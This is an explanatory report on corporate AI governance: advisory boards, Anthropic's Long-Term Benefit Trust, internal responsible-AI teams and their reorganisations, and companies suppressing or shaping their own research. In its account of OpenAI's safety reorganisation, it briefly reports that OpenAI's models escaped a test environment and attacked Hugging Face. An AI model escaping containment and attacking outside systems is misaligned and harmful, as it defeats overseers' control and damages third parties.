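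OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT, as the council wanted, but others had also objected. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the reversal to staff, investors and advisors. A serious technical problem might also have been reason enough for a company to stop. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the system for checking ages mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million under-age users a week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them.

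OpenAI's staff can apparently delay a product without help from a board. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised. Researchers who test a model know things about it that a council of psychologists cannot find out.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

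Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has much more formal power than any of these advisory bodies. It owns a special class of stock that has no economic value but entitles it to elect and remove directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of particular beneficiaries. That purpose, which is also the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are supposed to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company.

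The Trust's majority was less solid in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director as of early October 2026. The Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty since a director resigned in May, so it had only three directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and a representative of investors. If the two groups had disagreed, the chief executive would have had the casting vote, so the Trust's delay in filling the seat had given management a way to prevail over the body set up to check it.

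Anthropic says the trustees choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic". One trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But banning trustees from owning shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest if they can later work for the company. A cooling-off period would be an easy remedy.

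It is also unclear which decisions the Trust can stop. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the Trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. In the company's charter, loops found that the Trust had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust would then have to act through the directors it had elected. The trust agreement might give the Trust further powers or take some away, and loops called on Anthropic to publish the agreement.

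Before Anthropic's stock market filing, the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. According to *Who controls powerful AI?* (Dastin and Kerber, 2026), the October 2026 filing gave the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

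If that is right, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. Protection from investors is worth having, but critics who accuse the company of safety-washing are mostly worried about its leaders, and the Trust could restrain those leaders only while they or much of the staff were willing to accept it.

Experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Anthropic's structure leaves it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Even a determined trustee would therefore have trouble showing that the company had strayed from its purpose. The four trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist, which fits thezvi's description of the Trust as a good governance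 body and not an AI safety body. The Trust's visible record so far consists of appointments. Two of its directors, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the Trust's influence may depend on what they do when a release looks dangerous and a competitor is about to launch.

The table sets these bodies side by side, with Meta's board as it stood in 2023.

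| Body | Who chooses members | Formal power | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Advice | None before Google dissolved it |
| Axon's first board | Axon chose the first members | Advice, with a promise of consultation | Members credited it with keeping out facial recognition and ending a social media tool |
| Partnership on AI | Organisations join as members | None over companies | Access Now saw no change in companies' attitudes |
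| Meta's Oversight Board | A formation committee, then the board's own committee | Binding rulings on content | Overrides Meta's decisions about posts |
| OpenAI's council | OpenAI | Advice | Shaped parental controls; opposed adult mode, which OpenAI shelved |
| Anthropic's Trust | Trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Elects four of seven directors | Appointments of directors |

### What a mass resignation means

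One lesson people can draw from Axon is that the board failed, since it voted against a modest trial and the company announced a far more aggressive plan within weeks. The opposite lesson is that resigning in public is an advisory board's only real power, and that it worked at Axon. Some campaigners evidently believe in that power. In July 2020, before Facebook's Oversight Board had begun work, a coalition of advocacy groups urged five of its members to demand real authority or "publicly step down", in a letter reproduced in Accountable Tech's *Advocacy groups release open letter* (2020).

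Resignation does not appear to be the only real power boards have. Axon gave up the social media tool and kept out facial recognition while the members were still there, and OpenAI shelved adult mode without a mass resignation from its council. Both companies may have acted because they feared a mass resignation, but that is hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion.

The board failed only in part. It did not stop the announcement, and its members concluded that Axon had "fundamentally failed to embrace the values" they had tried to instil. But a board can lose its last argument after winning several earlier ones. The resignations also probably added to the pressure on Axon, even if the pause came first, because nine experts who had seen the company's plans from inside were now telling its customers not to trust it.

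Exit seems most useful for stopping a particular project that the public would dislike if it knew the details. The Axon members left together over one named project that Axon could pause, and they had little to lose financially. Access Now left alone over a general disappointment, and there is no sign that any company changed course as a result. At Google, one refusal and a petition were enough to bring down the council, but no product changed, because the dispute was about the council itself. Exit would be much less useful against a slow change in a company's priorities, because there would be no obvious time to leave.

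A board can also use this power only once. The Axon members who resigned had valued what they called an "unparalleled view" of the products police suppliers were considering, and had used it to inform the public and lawmakers. They had already left the board when Axon bought a military drone maker, so they were not there to be consulted.

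## Responsible-AI teams inside companies

Unlike outside advisers, a company's own responsible-AI team can read internal test results and talk to the engineers, so it can catch a defect while it is still easy to fix. But the team's members are criticising the company that pays and promotes them, and they seldom have the authority to stop a launch.

### From a concern to a launch decision

Two interview studies describe this work in detail. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people from established technology companies with more than 1,000 employees each, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They call these people "ethics owners", because in corporate jargon whoever "owns" a project is responsible for seeing it through across the organisation. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly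 with current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and gave the interviewees pseudonyms. They had approached more than 150 people, but many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised against it.

Suppose a member of a responsible-AI team discovers that a new voice assistant misunderstands people with one regional accent far more often than everyone else. They would first tell the product's engineers, who would probably be sympathetic. Ali and colleagues heard that product staff were mostly agreeable but often asked for advice late, for example after they had trained the model. By then, a remedy such as recording more speakers and retraining the model could take months.

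Some product teams never consult their company's responsible-AI team. A director called Siva said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that such issues "rarely surface" at a well-managed company, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

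The product manager decides whether to spend those months on the accent problem, and the ethics worker can only ask. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that was "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Ethics workers therefore rely on persuasion. One of them, Kate, very rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers. Instead, she offers to help them make "a better product". That argument should work for the voice assistant, since people with the accent are potential customers, but it is weak when the harm falls on people who will never buy the product, or when the harmful feature is what makes the product profitable.

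Companies judge product teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, and promotions depend on those figures, so even a sympathetic product manager has targets to meet. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. When ethics workers offered engineers a tool for comparing how well a model served different groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer.

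If the voice assistant's product manager does agree to a fix, a reorganisation may undo the agreement by bringing in a new manager who hasn't agreed to it. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Ethics workers rely on personal relationships to get things done, so a reorganisation sets them back more than it does colleagues with formal authority.

The ethics worker can still go to senior leaders. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Dave expected to have to blow the whistle one day and had no protection, so he left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. Many interviewees mentioned Google's break with Timnit Gebru as a warning, and many thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds. It is therefore sensible for an employee to keep quiet at this stage. If they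 do, the voice assistant goes on sale even though nobody at the company decided that the accent problem was acceptable.

Metcalf and colleagues think that giving ethics owners more authority would not be enough, because many of them share the beliefs that cause the trouble. These ethics owners trust talented engineers to judge moral questions, expect technical answers to social problems and accept that the market limits what they can ask for. People who think this way tend to choose remedies such as checklists, which may offer only "the illusion of completion". Metcalf and colleagues compare the danger to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On one sociologist's account, NASA's engineers and managers followed reasonable procedures and gradually came to treat warning signs as normal.

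A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent "sensitive" uses to a committee for approval. Under such a system, someone would have had a formal chance to ask about accents before the engineers trained the model, and the ethics worker would not have needed a friend on the product team.

### A review of 161 studies

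These interviews show how a concern stalls, but not how often. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025.

In earlier studies, responsible-AI work was improvised. Many developers did not think fairness had anything to do with their jobs, and those who tested for bias often did so because of a public incident. In studies since 2023, more companies have regular tests, written records and jobs devoted to responsible AI. Some of the better evidence comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

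Companies still give responsible-AI work weak support. More than 120 of the studies report that firms often give it lower priority than other AI development. Teams are understaffed, and leaders resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find the work even harder. Many practitioners also lack training. Practitioners in one study ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair.

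Responsible-AI work has become more professional without gaining much support. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because some of the new structures may be "symbolic compliance", meaning committees and paperwork that satisfy a rule without changing what the company does. They cite research on American personnel departments, which became more professional in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts treated the new procedures as evidence that firms were trying, even where their practices had not changed. If the same is happening in AI, a count of new job titles will overstate the progress.

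Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and controlled experiments in only two. The interviews are good evidence of where the work meets resistance. More than 120 studies report the same lack of support, so a few disgruntled employees are unlikely to have invented it. But people in most departments think their department deserves more money, and ethics workers probably do too.

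Interviews also can't establish whether these teams make products safer, because that would require comparing products with each other or over time. Even the growth in awareness is a little uncertain. Once companies had created responsible-AI jobs, researchers could more easily find people who held them, and those people would know more about the subject than a typical engineer.

Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, so researchers know least about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and similar companies, which now attract the most criticism. Deng and colleagues call for research inside these "frontier AI labs", where the pace and the stakes may create different problems.

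Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and one of the four people who wrote *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked at Google Research. Microsoft has a large responsible-AI programme and benefits if people believe such programmes are improving, so the good news in the review deserves a little more caution than the bad. However, all nine had already published studies of this kind, and they presumably think the work deserves more support than it gets.

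### Products that teams changed

Public examples of a team changing a product are scarce, but this doesn't prove that such changes are rare. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies seldom talk about products they chose not to launch. Some of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed said that early consultation could shape a product's direction, and several described problems where the solution was to leave AI out of the feature. Because the interviewees are anonymous, outsiders cannot check these accounts.

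Outsiders can check what happened at Twitter. In 2020 users complained that its photo-cropping software was more likely to keep white faces in view than Black ones. Twitter's own researchers tested the software and found modest biases in favour of white people and of women. In 2021 the company began showing most photos in full on its mobile apps, and the researchers concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

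In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw commercial tools that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces, after a review under its Responsible AI Standard. The company said experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement about what "emotions" are.

Outsiders had criticised both technologies before the companies acted, so the internal teams do not deserve all the credit. But a company cannot learn from a public complaint how large a bias is or which of its tools depend on bad science, so somebody with access to the product has to find out.

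### Telling a serious office from a symbolic one

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, a 2025 paper by the policy scholars Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, proposes a way for outsiders to judge these teams. They call an ethics office "symbolic" if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not promote them. They argue that such an office is symbolic because it lacks power within the company, even if its staff are sincere and give thoughtful advice.

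They take their definition of power from a 1971 theory of organisations. An office has power only if it meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree. It must help the company cope with uncertainty, such as how regulators and the public will react to a product. It must be hard to replace. It must also be central, which means that its work connects with that of other departments and that closing it would "quickly and substantially impede" the company's main business.

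An office rarely gains this kind of power on its own. Biddle and colleagues expect it to come from public or market pressure, from government, or from people the company needs to keep, such as major investors and workers who are hard to replace. This fits the interviews, in which ethics workers wanted regulation partly because it would make their leaders listen.

Biddle and colleagues give investigators a long list of questions in three groups:

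- **Is the office genuine?** Does it issue specific requirements to the people who develop the products, and does it justify them by the values the company has published?
- **Does it have power?** Must some projects get its approval? Can it refuse, has it ever refused, and do other departments obey?
- **Can it do the whole job, and can anyone check on it?** How do its budget and staff compare with those of the developers? Who can dismiss its members, and may former employees criticise the company freely?

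Even a powerful responsible-AI office can serve ethics-washing. It may be too small to oversee the company. It may apply its rules selectively, letting a product skip review when a deadline is close. In the worst case, wrongdoers inside the company co-opt it to cover up misconduct.

Biddle and colleagues add that a company that advertises its ethics office is obliged to answer serious questions about it, so a refusal is a reason to suspect ethics-washing, though not proof. This seems fair, but a good answer is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a large company can easily pay someone to write one. The most useful question on the list is about the office's past refusals, because a company that claims its ethics office once stopped a product has to name the product, and other people will know whether the story is true.

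Biddle and colleagues' test of centrality is harder to accept. They take companies' closing of ethics offices without much disruption as evidence that those offices were not central. But a factory can also run normally the morning after it dismisses its fire inspector. Twitter kept running after Elon Musk dismissed its AI ethics team in November 2022, yet the team had helped change how the site displayed photos. The test works better for an office that must approve every release, because closing it would stop launches until someone changed the rule.

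### Closures and transfers

A reorganisation is a chance to ask these questions, because companies usually have to explain the change. Who can block a release afterwards matters more than how many people moved.

In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation had already cut it to about seven before the layoffs. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in that office and in its product teams.

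By Biddle and colleagues' criteria, the dismissed team had little power, because Microsoft evidently thought it could do without the team. The surviving office had issued specific requirements, and a product had been withdrawn the year before, so Microsoft's programme was not entirely symbolic. Losing the team may still have mattered a good deal, because the interview studies found that concerns stall at the stage where somebody has to help a busy product team follow the rules.

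Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building its generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible development and that the change would help it meet future needs. A decent argument for the move is that ethics workers want product teams to involve them early, and those who sit with the engineers will hear about a product on the first day. But they may then report to a manager whose launch they want to delay.

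OpenAI has reorganised this work repeatedly. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, after both leaders of the team resigned. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. If Leike was right, the team was under-resourced in the way Biddle and colleagues describe, whatever its formal standing. OpenAI later broke up two smaller groups, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

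*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and whose work supports the company's safety framework. The reported closure came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

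An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks and on AI self-improvement all reported to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report of the closure. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, so part of the dispute is over whether to call that arrangement a team. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. Jain presumably does, but a head of safety with a few specialists may have less time to notice how two risks combine than a team that worked on nothing else.

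More importantly, if Jain wants to delay a model and the research staff want to release it, an executive who runs both safety and research has to settle the argument while also being responsible for the model's success. Delay is still possible, though. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after the reorganisation, which is some evidence of power in the sense Biddle and colleagues care about.

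OpenAI's head of ethics also left in August, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. A resignation is weaker evidence than a closure, since people leave good jobs for many reasons. It can still do damage if the office's influence depended on one person's relationships with product managers, as it often did for the ethics workers in the interview studies. The damage would be much smaller if the role carried the right to refuse a launch, because a successor would then rely less on building new relationships.

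Google did roughly the opposite of Meta. In early September 2026 it was due to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which deals with governments, as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats (Darth Sahara, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, 2026). DIGITIMES reported internal concerns that the team would lose independence and become worse at identifying risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions a fear that staff would lose access.

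The fear about access is understandable, because people who test a model need to talk to those building it, and a transfer to another division disrupts those relationships. The effect on independence is less clear. In global affairs, the team no longer belongs to the laboratory whose models it assesses, which should make criticism easier. But its new colleagues lobby governments on Google's behalf, and a frank finding that Gemini could help someone make a weapon would be awkward for them.

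Critics objected when Meta moved its responsible-AI staff closer to the product and when Google moved its own further away. Both objections have some force, because staff who work close to a product know more about it but are less free to criticise it. But neither location gives a team the right to refuse a release, and a team with that right could probably do its job in either place. Google could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many Gemini releases the team delayed or changed in the year before the transfer and in the year after it.

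## Company control over internal research and data

A company's staff can discover a harm long before outsiders do, but the public learns of the finding only if the company publishes it or somebody leaks it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies have more control over the evidence about their products than most industries have had. A soft-drink manufacturer has to commission a study to find out whether its drinks make people ill, whereas a social media company records its users' behaviour as part of running the service, and outsiders need those records to check its claims.

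Most of their examples concern social media, particularly Meta, but AI developers are in much the same position. Anyone can question a chatbot, but only its developer can see what millions of people say to it and whether they seem more distressed over time.

### Four ways to shape the evidence

The simplest way for a company to control its internal research is to keep a finding private. Companies that study their products routinely discover problems, and if the remedy is cheap they may well announce the problem and fix it. They are more tempted to stay silent when the only remedy would cost them much of their profit. Exxon's scientists made accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s, and asbestos companies were among the first to see what asbestos did to workers' lungs. None of these companies had a remedy that would preserve its profits, so they did not disclose what they knew.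 Technology companies can keep such findings private fairly easily, because their scientists generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the leaks so far point to a much larger body of suppressed research. They may be right, but leaks are a poor guide to what is typical because people tend to leak the most scandalous documents.

A company can also publish only the findings it likes. Meta's researchers have published papers linking Facebook with longer life, recovery after the death of a friend and higher voter turnout. These findings may all be true, but the published record is still lopsided if the company withholds papers on harm. A company can be just as selective about remedies. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. The bans came during a surge in hate speech in 2020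 that later subsided on other platforms too, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper about a remedy that failed. If a company tries ten useless remedies, and each has a one-in-ten chance of looking successful by luck, it can expect to have one apparent success to publish.

Researchers can tilt a result through the design of a study, before they collect any data. Twitter found that fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts, but it measured sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. The effect would have been much smaller if Twitter had measured from the moment of posting. Experiments in which people give up a platform for a few weeks can mislead because a harm such as depression may not go away in a month if it built up over years. The people who quit also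 still live among people who didn't, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

Finally, a company can make it hard for outsiders to do their own research. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let academics download large amounts of data, but they restricted access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, and X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Companies that still give access often require researchers to delete any post the company has removed. This rule protects privacy, but it also makes studies of harmful posts miss many of the worst ones.

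The privacy argument for restricting researchers' access to data has some basis, since Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through an academic. Some failures in data sharing are also accidental. Researchers in one Facebook programme waited almost two years for data, and several had published papers before anyone discovered that it left out nearly half of the users with identifiable political views. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was intentional. However, a company loses very little from such a mistake in data for academics, whereas the same mistake in its advertising data would lose it money.

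Companies can also choose whom to work with. For a large study of the 2020 American election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed its approval. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission". According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study and did not disclose them when the results came out. They compare this to filtering a factory's smoke only while someone is measuring it.

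### Two standards of proof

The most precise example in the analysis is the threshold for statistical significance in a 2010 study of Facebook and well-being. Meta's researchers counted a benefit as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, which is more lenient than the 0.05 used in most fields. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the thing being tested had no effect.

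In one of the 2020 election experiments, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower among users who stopped using the platform before the vote (p = 0.015). If leaving had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15 times in 1,000.

But the experiment measured many outcomes, and a researcher who tests enough of them will find something by luck. If 20 unrelated outcomes are all unaffected, the chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers therefore correct for multiple comparisons. In a common version, they rank the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply each by the number of tests and divide by its rank to get a q-value. For example, if the second smallest of ten p-values is 0.015, its q-value is 0.015 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.075. If researchers accept every finding with a q-value of up to 0.05, no more than about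 5% of those findings should be false alarms on average.

The fall in votes for Trump had a q-value of 0.076, which was not significant under the study's threshold but would have been under a looser one, such as 0.10.

| Rule | Where Meta's researchers or partners used it | Figure for the fall in votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.1 | Benefits to well-being | 0.015 | Significant |
| p below 0.05 | Benefits to voter turnout | 0.015 | Significant |
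| q below 0.05 | Possible effects on the 2020 election | 0.076 | Not significant |

The strict rule itself is easy to defend. The election researchers chose it before they saw the results, so they couldn't pick whichever rule gave a convenient answer, and they also published the uncorrected figure. The problem is applying it to harms but not to benefits. Suppose a platform has a real benefit and a real harm of the same size, each with a p-value of 0.015. Under the rules in the table, the benefit is reported as a finding and the harm as "no significant effect". A legislator who reads the summaries would conclude that the platform does good and no harm, although the evidence for each was equally strong.

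This doesn't show that Meta planned a double standard. Different people ran the studies a decade apart, and social scientists became much stricter between them because many well-known findings had failed to replicate. But the old papers are still in the literature, so the record is biased whatever the reason. The better remedy would be to hold claims of benefit to the strict rule as well, and to read "not significant" as "uncertain" rather than "no effect".

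### Google and the Gebru paper

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in 2020 is the best-known case of a company trying to stop a piece of AI research. Gebru and several colleagues had submitted a paper on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, to an academic conference. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft warned that the models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from datasets too large to audit, divert effort from other kinds of research and produce text fluent enough to fool people. Google already used such a model in its search engine.

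Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both sides' emails. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then decided that it fell below Google's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean said that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

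Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Two months later, Google summoned her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. At first nobody would tell her what the criticisms were, but a manager later offered to read them to her from a confidential document. She denied having resigned, writing in a post quoted by ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, that she "had asked for simple conditions first". Google also objected to an email in which she told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference.

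Whether Gebru resigned or was fired matters a lot to her but has less bearing on who controls research. In both accounts, Google's managers rejected a paper about a technology important to the company's business after she and her co-authors had submitted it, and kept the reviewers' names from her. Bak-Coleman and colleagues overstate the case by saying that Gebru refused to retract "published work". The conference had not yet published the paper, and most employers review work before it appears under their name.

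Dean's criticisms may also have been fair, but missing references are an odd reason to withdraw a paper. A conference's reviewers can ask for them, and the draft already had 128. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The paper still came out in March 2021, and the dispute brought it far more readers.

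Google had also begun requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as facial analysis or bias in its own services, according to *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation published in Insurance Journal. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this process.

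A senior manager at Google told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites like YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. Their draft raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version said they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the researchers had removed every reference to Google's products. Those edits probably misled readers more than the order to Gebru did, because nobody outside Google would have known about them without a leak.

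### Meta's research on children

Meta has faced the most detailed allegations. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. Six current and former researchers later told Congress that Meta responded by having lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto research on sensitive subjects. *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that two of them testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025. The disputed research was mostly about virtual reality headsets. As early as 2017, an employee estimated that 80 to 90% of the users in some virtual rooms were underage.

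Jason Sattizahn, one of the two, gave more detail in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025). He says that lawyers stopped some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, ruled out certain analyses, and edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen's leak. Abdalla and Abdalla write in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that the tobacco industry also gave lawyers this kind of role.

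Meta calls the allegations a "false narrative" built on selected examples. It denies that lawyers edit results or that it has a blanket ban on research about children under 13, and says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replies that the six never alleged a blanket ban and carried out many of the 180 studies themselves, under the restrictions they complain about. The number of studies doesn't show how freely they were conducted, since lawyers could have approved all 180 and still removed the awkward questions. Documents that the researchers gave Congress offer some support for the claim that questions were restricted. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office quotes guidance that teenagers in surveys "could not be asked questions which might lead them to discuss" dieting or body image. There can be good reasons to avoid questions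 that might upset teenagers, but a company that never asks about body image will not find out whether its product makes teenagers feel worse about their bodies.

Sattizahn also says that Meta erased a record of sexual harm to a child under 13. Meta says that privacy law required it to delete information collected from young children without a parent's consent. According to Sattizahn, the researchers had interviewed the mother, with her consent, and had recorded nothing that would identify the child. If so, Meta's legal argument is weak, but outsiders cannot check this account without the record.

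In a 2020 experiment called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who gave up Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that lawyers for American school districts allege in a court filing that Meta stopped the research and did not publish the result. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on how much people compared themselves with others, and another likened silence about it to the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

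Meta's defence has some merit. According to LegalReader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that they could not. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after they quit because they expect to. This would exaggerate the harm, whereas Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that short breaks understate it. Nobody can tell from one week's data which bias was larger. But a flawed method is a reason to publish the result with a warning or to run a better study, and according to the filing, Meta did neither.

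These documents have since proved costly in court. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect children, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent the next day, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay that amount, about a month of its revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. The settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether Meta had hidden its research. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, drawing on unredacted court documents, reports that Meta had also set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to poor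 mental health.

The verdicts may discourage companies from studying the harm their products cause. Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, points out that Meta once hired social scientists partly to show that it took harm seriously, and that their work has become a liability. A company that never looks for harm has no damaging studies to hand over. If Sattizahn is right, Meta's lawyers had already reached this conclusion, and AI developers have the same reason to reach it. Penalties for hiding research will work badly unless companies also face consequences for not doing it.

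### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects jobs and productivity. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing real research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He and at least one other team member who had left reportedly objected that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish negative findings, such as evidence of how many jobs AI might replace.

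Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, had made a similar complaint. He left in October 2024 partly because the constraints on publishing had "become too much". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had become so prominent that too many people reviewed its publications from too many angles. That sounds more like caution than a plan to deceive, but it could still keep the same papers from being published.

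The economists' reporting line makes the problem worse. Their head, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose job is to win political arguments for OpenAI. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a message that the company should build solutions to the problems it raises as well as publish research about them. This is a reasonable company policy, but it does not justify withholding a finding until a solution is ready, since governments and workers might have solutions of their own.

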